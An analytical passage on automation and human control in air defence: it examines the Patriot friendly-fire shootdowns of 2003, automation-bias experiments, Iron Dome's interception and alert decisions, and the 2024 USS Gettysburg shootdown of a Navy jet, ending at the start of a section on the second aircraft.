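US Central Command, which ran the war, also investigated. Its officials attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's IFF, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story. That explanation is accurate but omits the broad criteria and the missing communications, without which the IFF failure might not have been fatal.

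### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders ordered Patriot units to put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a second look before each shot.

On 2 April 2003 Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* when a Patriot computer reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later traced the false track to interference between radars.

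The tactical director, the officer controlling the batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only meant to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The system fired as soon as a launcher was ready.

The interceptors were PAC-3s, a newer type that destroys its target by hitting it directly. Near the end of its flight, a PAC-3 searches for the target with its own radar. There was no ballistic missile to find, but the F/A-18 was nearby. According to MIT Technology Review, two PAC-3s killed White. Hawley doubts the crew knew at the time that they had hit an aircraft.

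Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, suggested that batteries close together had picked up one another's radar signals. He also argued that the interceptors had a separate fault, because they should have searched only a small area but made large course changes to reach friendly aircraft. If so, this fault could have made a false alarm fatal when it should only have wasted missiles.

The standby arrangement was meant to put a person back in the loop. The director understood "ready" as a step before a decision to fire, but the order removed the last obstacle to the computer firing. The crew could still have aborted the interceptors in flight. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the director for not doing so, because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort. Hawley considers that judgement hindsight, since the crew had done what they were trained to do.

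NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two batteries had mistaken the jet for a missile, and that Central Command's investigators found soldiers had broken standard launch procedures. The published summary did not specify which procedures. The finding does not necessarily contradict Hawley, because training and unit habits can depart from written procedure. Ricks (2004) noted in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that the public waited more than 20 months even for the summary.

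Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy missile site and destroyed it, but nobody was hurt.

### Two mistakes in eleven engagements

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18 per cent. Ding also counts the F-16 incident, which gives three errors in 12 engagements, or 25 per cent, but Patriot did not fire in that incident.

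Eleven engagements are too few to give a precise error rate. If they were independent, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 2 to 52 per cent. Patriot was right in nine of its ten engagements of supposed ballistic missiles but wrong in its only engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile. One case cannot establish an error rate for that kind of engagement, but it shows why a single figure for the whole system can mislead.

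The Defense Science Board judged eight of Patriot's nine successes certain and the ninth probable, and none of the missiles that Patriot engaged caused damage or casualties. Central Command told Arms Control Today that crews chose not to engage another six Iraqi missiles because of where they would land (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*).

The share of Patriot engagements that were mistakes depended heavily on how many friendly aircraft and enemy missiles were in the sky. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. The two mistaken shots amounted to one per 20,500 sorties, or about 0.005 per cent, but even that low rate produced two mistakes for nine correct engagements. If Iraq had fired 900 such missiles and the number of mistakes had stayed the same, only about 0.2 per cent of engagements would have been errors.

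Patriot's settings suited a war with many missiles, and the Defense Science Board called its largely automatic protocol a poor match for the conditions in Iraq. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* adds that the coalition had quickly gained control of the air, so friendly aircraft were far more common than threats.

Firing at supposed ballistic missiles was still reasonable on average under the expected-loss rule. If a missed missile might kill 28 people, as at Dhahran, and a mistaken shot kills two, firing makes sense whenever the chance that the target is a missile exceeds 7 per cent. About 90 per cent of Patriot's supposed ballistic missiles were real. The better criticism is that the Army could easily have avoided many of the errors, without letting more missiles through, by using narrower criteria, working communications and a clear launch order.

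### What the inquiries blamed

The Defense Science Board named three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF worked very badly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had put enough effort into fixing it. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not share information well, so a battery could be "very much alone". The third shortfall was in Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software, and the board wanted operators to have more control over the system.

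The Army's inquiry is classified, but Hawley quotes parts of it. The inquiry criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over judgement, and a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". It considered Patriot too lethal for crews with so little training.

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who led the Army's air defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team there traced the shootdowns to the system's design. Engineers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators, without checking whether people could do it. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training did not cover this. The Army also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions.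 Crews became good at the routines and assumed this meant they were ready.

When something went wrong, the operators had little reason to doubt the computer and little practice in checking it. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever mode it is in. The Tornado shootdown supports this view, since the crew launched the missile themselves but accepted the computer's classification of the aircraft.

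Ding puts more weight on how the Pentagon buys software. The contractor finished most of the development before operators tested the system, and by then it was too late to change the basic design. Ding doubts that more experienced crews could have prevented much, because crews had too little time and information to overrule the computer.

That seems right for the false missile track, which crews had little means of checking in seconds. It is less convincing for the Tornado, where a crew willing to wait would probably have seen the classification change. The F/A-18 might have survived if the director had remembered which mode the batteries were in, and remembering that depends on basic training as well as design. Despite this contrast, Hawley and Ding both trace the crews' difficulties to decisions that engineers and officials had made years before.

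Hawley had predicted this kind of accident in 1992 and his field is human performance, so he is not a neutral witness. But the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions separately, and later tests further supported them.

### Experiments on monitoring and automation bias

Psychologists had studied these problems in the laboratory before the war. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'*, had 24 people steer and manage fuel by hand in a flight simulator while an automated system monitored the engines for faults. The system sometimes missed a fault, which the participants were supposed to notice.

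The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. Participants whose automation had constant reliability, whether high or low, caught about 33 per cent of its failures, compared with 82 per cent for those whose automation varied. In a further experiment, people who had only the engines to watch were good at catching the failures. This suggests that participants in the first experiment missed failures because they had turned their attention to other tasks, not because the failures were hard to see.

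In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students fly simulated flights with gauges that the students knew to be fully reliable. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

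Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, call the first kind of mistake an error of omission and the second an error of commission, and they put the Patriot shootdowns in the second group. The comparison is fair, but Patriot crews were in a harder position than Skitka's students, who had correct gauges in front of them. The crew that shot down the Tornado received no IFF reply from the aircraft and had no data from another radar.

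Students in a simulator also don't face death if they ignore a real warning, so the percentages should not be applied to soldiers. But the experiments do support training crews with confusing scenarios and unannounced surprises, as the Defense Science Board's full report recommended, because people watched more carefully when the machine's performance varied. Such training would let crews see the computer fail before they had to rely on it in a war.

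### The Army and the Navy

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis, which has similar automatic functions, to show how an organisation can encourage automation bias. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. For Aegis, the Navy assigned several people to identify each track and trained its crews to expect equipment to fail.

The comparison suggests that policy matters but doesn't isolate its effect. Aegis's doctrine statements give crews finer control than Patriot's automatic mode, and an Aegis ship has a full operations room, while a Patriot battery has a small crew in a van. The Army also expected to face ballistic missiles, which leave less time to respond.

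Navy training was also not always as sceptical as the comparison implies. The 1991 manual that Kahn and colleagues cite warns that IFF equipment may be faulty, but it also advises that, if time is short and no correct reply arrives, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew following this advice could have made the same decision about the Tornado. The crew of the *Vincennes*, who made the decisions themselves, killed 290 people, whereas the Patriot batteries killed three. That difference mostly reflects what each crew happened to hit, but it is not evidence in favour of human decision-making either.

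### The remedies and their price

After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force, which controlled the airspace, barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller specifically authorised the shot. This rule would probably have saved the Tornado, since a controller with a wider view of the airspace would have had a better chance of recognising it.

But the timelines for ballistic missiles are often too short for such a request. In the example above, the crew have five seconds to describe the threat, get an answer and act on it. Detecting the missile 20 km further away would add only ten more seconds. Hawley says the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight.

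The units did not fire again during the invasion, and Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles at them, so the restriction did no visible harm. Hawley attributes this to luck. The restriction replaced a small risk to each friendly flight with a large risk to anyone under a missile. That could make sense if commanders had good reason to believe Iraq had nearly run out of missiles, but it would be dangerous as a general rule. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar restrictions were still in force.

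The Army later replaced leaving launchers on standby with a less drastic solution, a software setting called Weapon Safe. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) explains that the setting requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. This separates preparing a launcher from agreeing to a shot, so an order to bring launchers to ready should no longer fire anything by itself. The setting does not make the classification more accurate, and the operator still has to decide in the same few seconds.

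The Army also tried a larger battalion command post, modelled partly on the operations room of an Aegis cruiser. It reasoned that two people in a van could no longer manage an engagement alone. In 2006 it tested the new command post with PDB-6, software meant to correct problems from the war. According to Hawley, friendly-fire errors like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent" in the test, and the crews had not reached the standard their training was supposed to achieve. The request to release the software mostly left out these problems.

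Training later improved only in part. Instructors added cases like the 2003 shootdowns and taught operators how to question the computer's classification. Hawley's team demonstrated a course built around difficult cases and feedback. Units gained access to the extra training equipment, but few adopted the teaching method, which the team considered more important. Soldiers also kept moving to other posts before they became expert. After a further operational test, the Pentagon's head of testing, Michael Gilmore, said that Patriot now needed more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

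By 2017, according to Hawley, instructors had stopped teaching crews that the system is always right, but courses were not much longer than before. Tests of new software still produced errors like those of 2003, especially when events did not go as planned.

Connecting batteries to other radars is a more promising remedy for their isolation. The Defense Science Board had hoped that Patriot would gradually become part of MEADS, a joint project with European firms, but the United States decided in 2011 not to buy MEADS. The Army chose the Integrated Battle Command System, a network that combines tracks from different radars and lets crews use launchers from more than one battery. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in 2023. The network makes a crew less likely to depend on a single radar's false track, but the crew also has to rely on it to match tracks correctly, a task that caused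 confusion on the *Vincennes*.

Patriot came under suspicion again after friendly fire brought down American jets over Kuwait in 2026, although early accounts differed on whether a Kuwaiti Patriot or a Kuwaiti fighter had shot them down (New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI*).

### Where Hawley would use automatic mode

Hawley wants the Army to keep automatic mode. He thinks a saturation attack with ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who approve every shot, as well as operators on the loop who interrupt the computer too often because they don't trust it enough. If six missiles arrive together and an operator has five seconds to decide, that leaves less than a second for each.

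He sets conditions for using it. Crews must accept that the system makes mistakes, learn from experience when to trust it, and practise hard cases at length. Developers should test designs with skilled operators early enough to change them. He also argues, more strongly, that even well-trained people are poor at supervising a fast automated system for hours and then stepping in at the right moment. If he is right, better training can reduce the errors but cannot make the veto reliable.

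Automatic fire then depends mostly on what people arrange beforehand. Commanders can switch it on when intelligence points to a mass attack and switch it off afterwards, limit it to ballistic missiles, and set criteria that fit the enemy's actual weapons. The batteries were already limited to ballistic missiles when the false track appeared in April 2003, so that limit isn't enough by itself.

A mass missile attack while friendly aircraft are overhead is harder still to handle, and the Defense Science Board expected Patriot to face missiles and aircraft at the same time in future wars. It recommended protected corridors for returning aircraft, much as Hill had kept fighters above the gun belt in 1944. This requires route planners to know where the batteries are and battery crews to know the routes.

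## Iron Dome and the choice of which rockets to intercept

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews did not fire at six Iraqi missiles because of where they would land. That choice is routine with Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets. The state-owned company Rafael began developing the system after Hezbollah, an armed movement in Lebanon, fired more than 4,000 rockets into Israel in 2006. Iron Dome made its first interception in April 2011.

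An Iron Dome battery has a radar, a control centre and three or four launchers, each with up to 20 interceptors, and can defend up to 150 square kilometres, according to *Iron Dome (Israel)*, a profile by the think tank CSIS. Each Tamir interceptor costs about $50,000. Most of the rockets it faces are unguided and many would land in fields, so firing at all of them would waste interceptors that a town might need minutes later.

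### From launch to predicted impact

The radar detects a rocket soon after launch and follows it as it climbs. Once the motor burns out, only gravity and air resistance act on an unguided rocket, so the computer can use the measured path to calculate where the rocket will land. If that point is in a protected area, the computer marks the rocket as a threat.

Iron Dome then compares more than 800 possible interceptions for each threat within a few seconds, according to the trade report Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*. It looks for a launcher and meeting point that would allow it to destroy the rocket outside the protected area while respecting no-fire zones and keeping clear of friendly aircraft. The interceptor flies to the meeting point, finds the rocket with its own sensor and explodes beside it.

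Early predictions of where a rocket will land can be wrong by hundreds of metres. Without air resistance, a rocket's range is v² sin(2θ)/g, where v is its speed at launch, θ the launch angle and g the acceleration due to gravity. A 1 per cent error in the speed therefore shifts the predicted impact by about 2 per cent of the range. For a rocket that flies 40 km, that is 800 metres, enough to move the predicted impact from a suburb to a field. The error shrinks as the radar collects more measurements, but waiting for a better prediction leaves less time to intercept the rocket.

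The table compares flight times with the public warning times listed in The Jerusalem Post's *Time you have between hearing siren and rocket landing*. The distances from Gaza are approximate, and the flight times assume a 45-degree launch and no air resistance.

| Town | Distance from Gaza | Flight time | Public warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sderot | 3 km | 25 s | 15 s |
| Ashkelon | 13 km | 51 s | 30 s |
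| Ashdod | 30 km | 78 s | 45 s |
| Beersheba | 40 km | 90 s | 60 s |
| Tel Aviv | 60 km | 111 s | 90 s |

Real flights can last longer. In The Times of Israel's *IDF officer lays out Code Red siren dilemmas*, an officer of the Home Front Command, the military's civil defence branch, put the flight time of a Grad rocket with a 40 km range at two minutes. A battery's crew usually has less time than the people running for shelter, because the interceptor needs time to reach the rocket.

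### What the crew decides

Accounts differ on whether a person approves each launch. Lieutenant Dima Kisilov was in command when a battery fired at four rockets heading from Egypt's Sinai Peninsula to the Israeli town of Eilat in February 2017. In Ynetnews' *Trigger fingers*, he said "there's no such thing as auto-pilot". The radar also picked up birds and clouds, he said, and he had to judge whether a rocket threatened Israel or belonged to the fighting inside Sinai. He had at most 15 seconds to decide. In an episode that lasted 14 seconds, he asked a technician, who was seeing slightly different data, what the screen showed, and then ordered the interception.

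An operator named Elisha said in Israel Today's *Everything You Wanted Know About Israel's Iron Dome* that machines should not make interception decisions alone, and the article says soldiers make the final decision. Defense Update describes software that proposes a plan and fires only when the operator agrees. The operator can also pick another plan or override the software.

*How Israel's Breakthrough Missile-Defense System Came to Be* (Raviv, 2018) reports, by contrast, that the developers left the choice to fire entirely to the automated system to save time. Five soldiers would monitor it but would have no time to press a button.

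Kisilov's account is better evidence of what crews have done, because he described an interception he ordered himself. But he gave it with the head of Israel's air defences listening, and the military had an interest in presenting its officers as in charge. Raviv's account concerns the system's development and may describe what it can do rather than how crews normally use it. Both accounts could be right if Iron Dome, like Patriot, has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. Watts and Bode warn that public information on automation in air defence is vague and sometimes contradictory. The available accounts don't establish whether crews switch to automatic fire during mass barrages.

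Crews could still approve each interception in a large attack, because the software filters out rockets that threaten nothing. On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, fired 1,400 rockets in 20 minutes. If four batteries had shared them equally, each crew would have faced one every 3.4 seconds. If only a fifth were heading for protected areas, each crew would have had one to approve every 17 seconds. These are averages, though. If ten threats had reached one battery together, a crew with 15 seconds to decide would have had 1.5 seconds for each. Elisha said that in a barrage soldiers have to choose "in a flash" which rockets to shoot down.

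### Rockets left to fall

Iron Dome's software also decides which rockets not to intercept. If it classes a rocket as harmless, nobody has to approve that decision, and an operator who disagreed would have to notice the rocket among many others and intervene within seconds.

Iron Dome does not intercept most rockets. Tollast (2025), in *Israel's Iron Dome system overwhelmed on October 7, inquiry reveals*, cites an estimate that militants fired about 4,500 rockets in one conflict, and that the system shot down 735 of the 800 rockets and mortar shells it had identified as threatening populated areas. More than four rockets in five were left to fall or failed on their own. Tollast dates the conflict to the summer of 2021, but that year's fighting was in May, and the numbers better fit the war of July and August 2014.

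The 92 per cent success rate in this example covers only rockets the software classified as dangerous. If 20 of the other 3,700 had been misjudged and had hit houses, the official rate would still be 92 per cent, but including them would lower it to just under 90. A published interception rate therefore does not measure how often the software wrongly predicts where rockets will land.

The military decides which areas to protect. Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, then head of air defence, told Ynetnews in 2017 that Israel could not protect everything in a large war and would give densely populated areas and important assets priority over open country. Israeli officers make this decision in advance, when they have time to think, as the British commander did when he cleared fighters from the gun belt in 1944.

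A correct prediction can still lead to a death if the map is wrong about who is there. Elisha gave the example of a child playing in a sandy area outside a city, whom the radar would not detect. That is a good reason to let soldiers override the software, but they would have to know about the child. On 7 October rockets killed 14 people, seven of them in "unprotected Bedouin communities", according to JNS's *IDF report highlights failure of air-defense system on Oct. 7*. JNS does not explain whether these places lacked shelters, Iron Dome cover or both, so the deaths can't be attributed to the choice of protected areas alone.

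The threshold for firing also depends on how many interceptors are left. In a barrage, firing at a doubtful threat might use up the last interceptor available for a rocket that would hit a block of flats. Haimovich said in 2018 that in calm periods he would intercept threats he would let pass in an emergency, and would fire two interceptors at one threat if necessary.

### False alarms

On the night of 25 March 2018, Iron Dome batteries launched interceptors after the system misclassified machine-gun fire from a Hamas exercise in Gaza as rockets heading for the Israeli village of Zikim. Ahronheim (2018), in *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*, counts ten interceptors, while Gross, in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, counts about 20. The interceptors self-destructed when they found no target.

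Haimovich told reporters that the crew had five seconds to decide and that there had been neither a human nor a technical error. He said the battery commander had made the right decision, which is further evidence that a person approved these launches. Given what the computer showed, the commander could hardly have done better in five seconds. But the military had made the system more sensitive days or weeks earlier because it expected demonstrations along the border, and this made the false alarm more likely.

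The mistake also endangered people in Gaza. Israeli tanks shelled two Hamas positions that night, and Gross suggests the army may have wrongly believed the gunfire was aimed at Israel.

The risk was already known. In November 2015, gunfire inside Gaza had set off an interceptor after an upgrade made the system more sensitive, according to Ynetnews' *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015). The Jerusalem Post's *Rocket alert sirens sound near Gaza border* reports another launch, which the army blamed on "incorrect identification".

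### Friendly aircraft

During the fighting of May 2021, an Iron Dome interceptor nearly destroyed an Israeli F-15. Israel Hayom's *Iron Dome missile almost hit Israeli F-15 during Gaza conflict* (2021) reports that the jet was misidentified as a target. Israel National News, citing Channel 12, reported instead that the crew fired at a rocket, and that the interceptor changed course and locked on to the F-15 when the jet entered the area. In both accounts the crew noticed and ordered the interceptor to self-destruct. Shrapnel hit the jet, but it landed safely.

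If the second account is right, the decision to fire was correct and no check beforehand would have prevented the danger. The crew saved the jet by watching the interceptor after launch. The Patriot crews who shot down the F/A-18 in 2003 also had an abort command but did not use it.

In the same conflict a battery shot down one of the army's own Skylark drones. Its operators classified the drone as hostile and decided to fire, according to The Jewish Press (2021). A preliminary inquiry found that they had followed the rules, and blamed the drone's operator for failing to coordinate the flight with the air force. A source familiar with the case said the drone's operator had also not answered a query. The War Zone's *Israel Admits Iron Dome Battery Shot Down One Of Its Own Drones* notes that drones of this size are unlikely to carry identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment. The smallest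 Skylark weighs about seven kilograms.

The War Zone also cites a *Haaretz* report that a foreign aviation authority had let Israel keep its airspace open to airliners during the fighting. Israeli officials had argued that Iron Dome could tell hostile aircraft from harmless ones. The loss of a small drone without IFF is weak evidence against this claim, since an airliner is far larger and normally broadcasts its identity. The F-15 incident is more troubling, particularly if the interceptor switched targets by itself after launch.

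### The attacks of 2023 to 2026

On 7 October 2023 Hamas launched about 3,700 rockets in four hours while its fighters crossed into Israel. Iron Dome failed to stop about half of them, according to a Channel 12 report on a military inquiry, which JNS and Tollast both cite. Israel National News, citing the air force's investigation, gives different figures: about 1,000 rockets were aimed at the area around Gaza, and about 500 of those were intercepted.

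The air force's figures are easier to believe. Intercepting half of 3,700 rockets would take at least 1,850 interceptors. In 2018, Ahronheim counted ten batteries in all of Israel, which together could hold 600 to 800 interceptors. Even if Israel had bought a few more by 2023, most batteries would have had to empty their launchers about twice that morning, and only a few batteries were in the south.

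Battery failures and interceptor shortages seem to have been bigger problems than a lack of decision time. Some batteries failed in the first minutes for reasons the military did not specify. Others ran out of interceptors, which faster software or quicker approval would not have prevented. Hamas fighters had cut the supply routes, and an officer and two soldiers died trying to bring more interceptors. The inquiry's main lesson was to deploy more batteries even in quiet periods.

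In May 2026 Rafael's chairman, Yuval Steinitz, put the number of rockets from Hamas and Hezbollah since October 2023 at about 40,000 and Iron Dome's success rate against them at 98 or even 99 per cent, according to Fakti's *Israeli army*, which cites Reuters. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) later published a lower count of about 20,000 launches from Lebanon and 10,200 from Gaza over three years, including missiles and drones, according to David Hacohen's (2026) Hebrew article *100,000 targets attacked, 31,000 launches at Israel*.

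Steinitz's rate comes from Rafael, which sells the system, and is hard to reconcile with 7 October. If the 500 rockets that got through around Gaza were all threats, a failure rate of 2 per cent would require at least 25,000 threatening rockets. That would mean five in six of everything fired from Gaza and Lebanon was on course for a protected area, compared with fewer than one in five in the earlier war. The rate could be right only if most of the 500 were heading for open ground, or if it leaves out batteries that could not fire.

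Deaths are a rougher measure, but they depend less on how terms are defined. Ynetnews gives one death per 110 rockets in the Gaza war of 2008–09, before Iron Dome, and one per 750 in 2014. In 2021, 13 people died in Israel while militants fired about 4,300 rockets, or one death per 330 rockets. On 7 October 2023 the rate was one per 264. Iron Dome probably explains part of the improvement since 2009, but shelters, sirens and the accuracy of the rockets also affect these numbers.

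Israel's air defences together, including the longer-range Arrow and David's Sling, had stopped about 92 per cent of more than 400 Iranian ballistic missiles by late March 2026, according to the IDF. Headlines often credit Iron Dome with stopping these missiles, as in The Zambian Observer's *Israel's Iron Dome Triumph*, which cites the IDF figure.

### Iron Beam

Iron Beam is a 100-kilowatt laser that Rafael developed to work beside Iron Dome. It heats one spot on a rocket, mortar bomb or drone until something essential fails (Business Standard, *A laser dome*, 2026). Its range is up to 10 km, but fog, dust and heavy rain weaken the beam. Each shot costs a few dollars. Greenberg's *Israel tests Iron Dome with Iron Beam, pairing missiles with laser pulses* (2026) reports that crews ran the laser from Iron Dome's control centre in tests that the defence ministry announced in June 2026.

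The laser beam reaches the target at once but needs four to five seconds after locking on to destroy it. A Tamir at its top speed of about 850 m/s takes 5.9 seconds to fly 5 km and 11.8 seconds to fly 10 km. Compared with the Tamir, the laser saves a second or two at 5 km, about seven seconds at 10 km, and no time below roughly 4 km. It may help more after firing begins, because an operator who recognises a mistake in the first second or two can switch the beam off, perhaps before it has done serious damage.

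The laser's shots are cheap, which weakens the financial reason for letting rockets fall, but it can fire at only one target at a time. At four to five seconds per rocket, it can destroy at most 12 to 15 a minute, and Hamas fired 70 a minute on 7 October. A person or a machine therefore still has to choose which rockets to target.

There is little combat experience to judge Iron Beam by. Earlier versions shot down about 40 Hezbollah drones in late 2024, and the military received the first full system in December 2025. FlightGlobal's *Rafael's Iron Beam laser air defence system enters operational service in Israel* reports Rafael's claim that the system is operational, but a senior defence official denied this in Zomer's *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but 'game-changing' laser shield remains offline* (2026). The official's account is more convincing, because Rafael's managers told Zomer that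 the system still needed adjustments. The air force thinks it needs 14 batteries to make a significant difference. In November 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *Israel to expand Iron Beam use as laser system* reported that the military expected to integrate its lasers more fully by the end of the year.

### Sirens without approval

The radar that guides Iron Dome also supplies the public warning system. The Home Front Command divides the country into areas called polygons, and the software sounds every siren in a polygon that a rocket threatens. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Revolutionizing rocket warnings*, the software draws an ellipse around the predicted impact point, shrinks it as new measurements arrive, and issues the alert at the last possible moment. A person may intervene, but the system can issue alerts without anyone's approval. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter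 is a decision, not a wire*, regard this as a good model for automation because people wrote the rules in advance and have tested them against thousands of real launches.

Automatic alarms are much easier to justify than automatic fire, which can bring down an aircraft by mistake. A false alarm only sends people to a shelter for a few minutes, and people can die if an alarm is late or missing.

A false alarm that sends 100,000 people to shelter for ten minutes wastes nearly 17,000 hours of their time in total, and Gross notes that repeated false alarms may teach people to ignore the sirens. The Home Front Command therefore gives up some warning time for accuracy. Israel National News reports that the military's sensors detect missiles launched from Lebanon 15 to 90 seconds before the siren sounds, and that hundreds of people have been hurt in recent years because they could not reach shelter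 in time. Private apps that pass on the raw radar data are often faster than the official alerts, but they skip the official checks (The Jerusalem Post interviewed the developer of one in March 2026).

Automation can also fail by not issuing warnings. Ynetnews reported that during one Iranian attack, more than 800 polygon alerts in central Israel overloaded the alert system and disabled its phone messages, and that missiles struck cities including Ramat Gan and Rishon LeZion without warning. Human approval would not have helped, because nobody could have reviewed that many alerts in the time available.

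## US jets shot down by friendly forces in the Red Sea and over Kuwait

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the crew of the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* had a few contacts to review, a far more manageable task than reviewing 800 alerts, but they misjudged two of them. They fired two SM-2 Standard missiles at two American F/A-18F Super Hornets that were coming in to land on the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. One jet was lost and the other narrowly escaped. In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es within minutes. The Navy has released a long investigation of the first incident, with many passages redacted. There is much less evidence on the second.

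### Before the shot

The *Truman* and its escorts had been in the Red Sea for about a week when, on the evening of 21 December, the carrier's aircraft attacked Houthi targets in Yemen for the first time. According to Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea* (2025), the Houthis hit back sooner than the *Gettysburg*'s crew expected, and the group spent several hours defending itself against cruise missiles and drones.

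The *Gettysburg* was in charge of the group's air defence but had sailed with it on only seven of the previous 45 days. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut their main joint exercise from ten days to two. Nobody from the cruiser had helped plan the strike. Investigators quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) found that people in the ship's operations room did not understand when the aircraft would leave, how they would return or how the Houthis might respond.

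During the evening, commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships against drones and missiles. The change surprised the *Gettysburg*'s captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to raise concerns. As the jets came back, some radio messages went unanswered, and observers on the cruiser came to believe every friendly aircraft had landed.

That belief probably contributed a lot to the shootdown, because if all the friendly aircraft are on deck, anything still flying towards the carrier must be hostile. A false expectation had also misled the crew of the *Vincennes*.

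### IFF and the data links

A ship like the *Gettysburg* recognises a friendly jet mainly by sending it an IFF query or by receiving the jet's own position report over Link 16, the radio network that American ships and aircraft use to exchange tracks. Both methods had been unreliable for weeks.

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16 failed for about three hours that evening and came back a little over two hours before the shooting. The IFF faults were intermittent. According to investigators quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, old replies stayed on the screen, encrypted Mode 5 replies did not appear, and some replies did not attach to the tracks the ship shared with others.

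The ship also had less radar information than usual. Its helicopter was landing, so the crew had reduced the main radar's coverage and restored it only shortly before they fired. The radar on the E-2D Hawkeye surveillance aircraft was also malfunctioning.

The watch changed while the jets were returning. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. This made the fault much more dangerous, because operators who believe IFF is working have reason to suspect a contact that does not reply, even though a missing reply means almost nothing when the system is broken. The new watch saw two contacts marked "unknown" and took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

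IFF may also have been the last safeguard. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an unofficial blog post from before the Navy released its findings, describes an automatic Mode 5 query before every missile launch, with a friendly reply blocking the launch. If that is right, one fault could have removed both the "friendly" label and the check meant to catch a missing label.

The Navy later found the same kind of IFF software problem on other ships. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis. Equipment faults do more to excuse the *Gettysburg* crew's mistake than the *Vincennes* crew's.

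### Who ordered it, and how much time there was

Hodges, the captain, decided to fire. Investigators called the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given everything the crew could have known, although they accepted that some of the causes were beyond his control. He had lost track of the situation, and his team could not help him regain it. He left the ship about a month later, which The Washington Times describes as the end of a standard two-year tour. The Navy has refused to say whom it punished.

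None of the published findings attributes the shots to an automatic mode. In the terms used here, a person was in the loop.

Investigators concluded that people across the group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the incident, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). The published accounts do not give that time in seconds, but the radar horizon allows a rough estimate. For a radar on a 20-metre mast, a jet at a height of 600 metres comes over the horizon almost 120 km away, and a sea-skimming missile at about 27 km. Navy jets returning to a carrier at night typically fly at about 250 knots (129 m/s) before slowing to land, and at that speed they would take about 15 minutes to cover 120 km. In the earlier example, a ship had 71 seconds to decide about a subsonic missile that had just crossed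 the horizon.

The crew therefore felt the time pressure of a missile attack, although a working radar could have followed the aircraft for many minutes. The reduced radar coverage may have made this worse, because a jet that first appears on the screen when full coverage returns can look as if it has just come over the horizon, as a missile would.

Speed should also have helped to tell the jets from cruise missiles, since Houthi cruise missiles fly more than twice as fast as a jet coming in to land. The Washington Times mentions "multiple data points" that should have shown the aircraft were friendly, and speed was probably one of them.

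The investigators' criticism is fair because checking was possible, even though a low threshold for firing at real missiles makes sense. If a missile might kill 37 people, as on the *Stark*, and a mistaken shot would kill the two people in a Super Hornet, firing has the lower expected loss whenever the chance that the contact is a missile exceeds about 5 per cent. But that calculation compares firing now with never firing. A captain who can spend another 20 seconds checking a contact's speed, and who still has a close-in gun in reserve, loses little by waiting.

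They also criticised a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates challenging an order that looks wrong. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) adds that they blamed people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This resembles the errors of omission in the automation bias experiments, because the crew treated a missing label as information, although nobody had told the new watch which equipment to distrust.

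### The second aircraft

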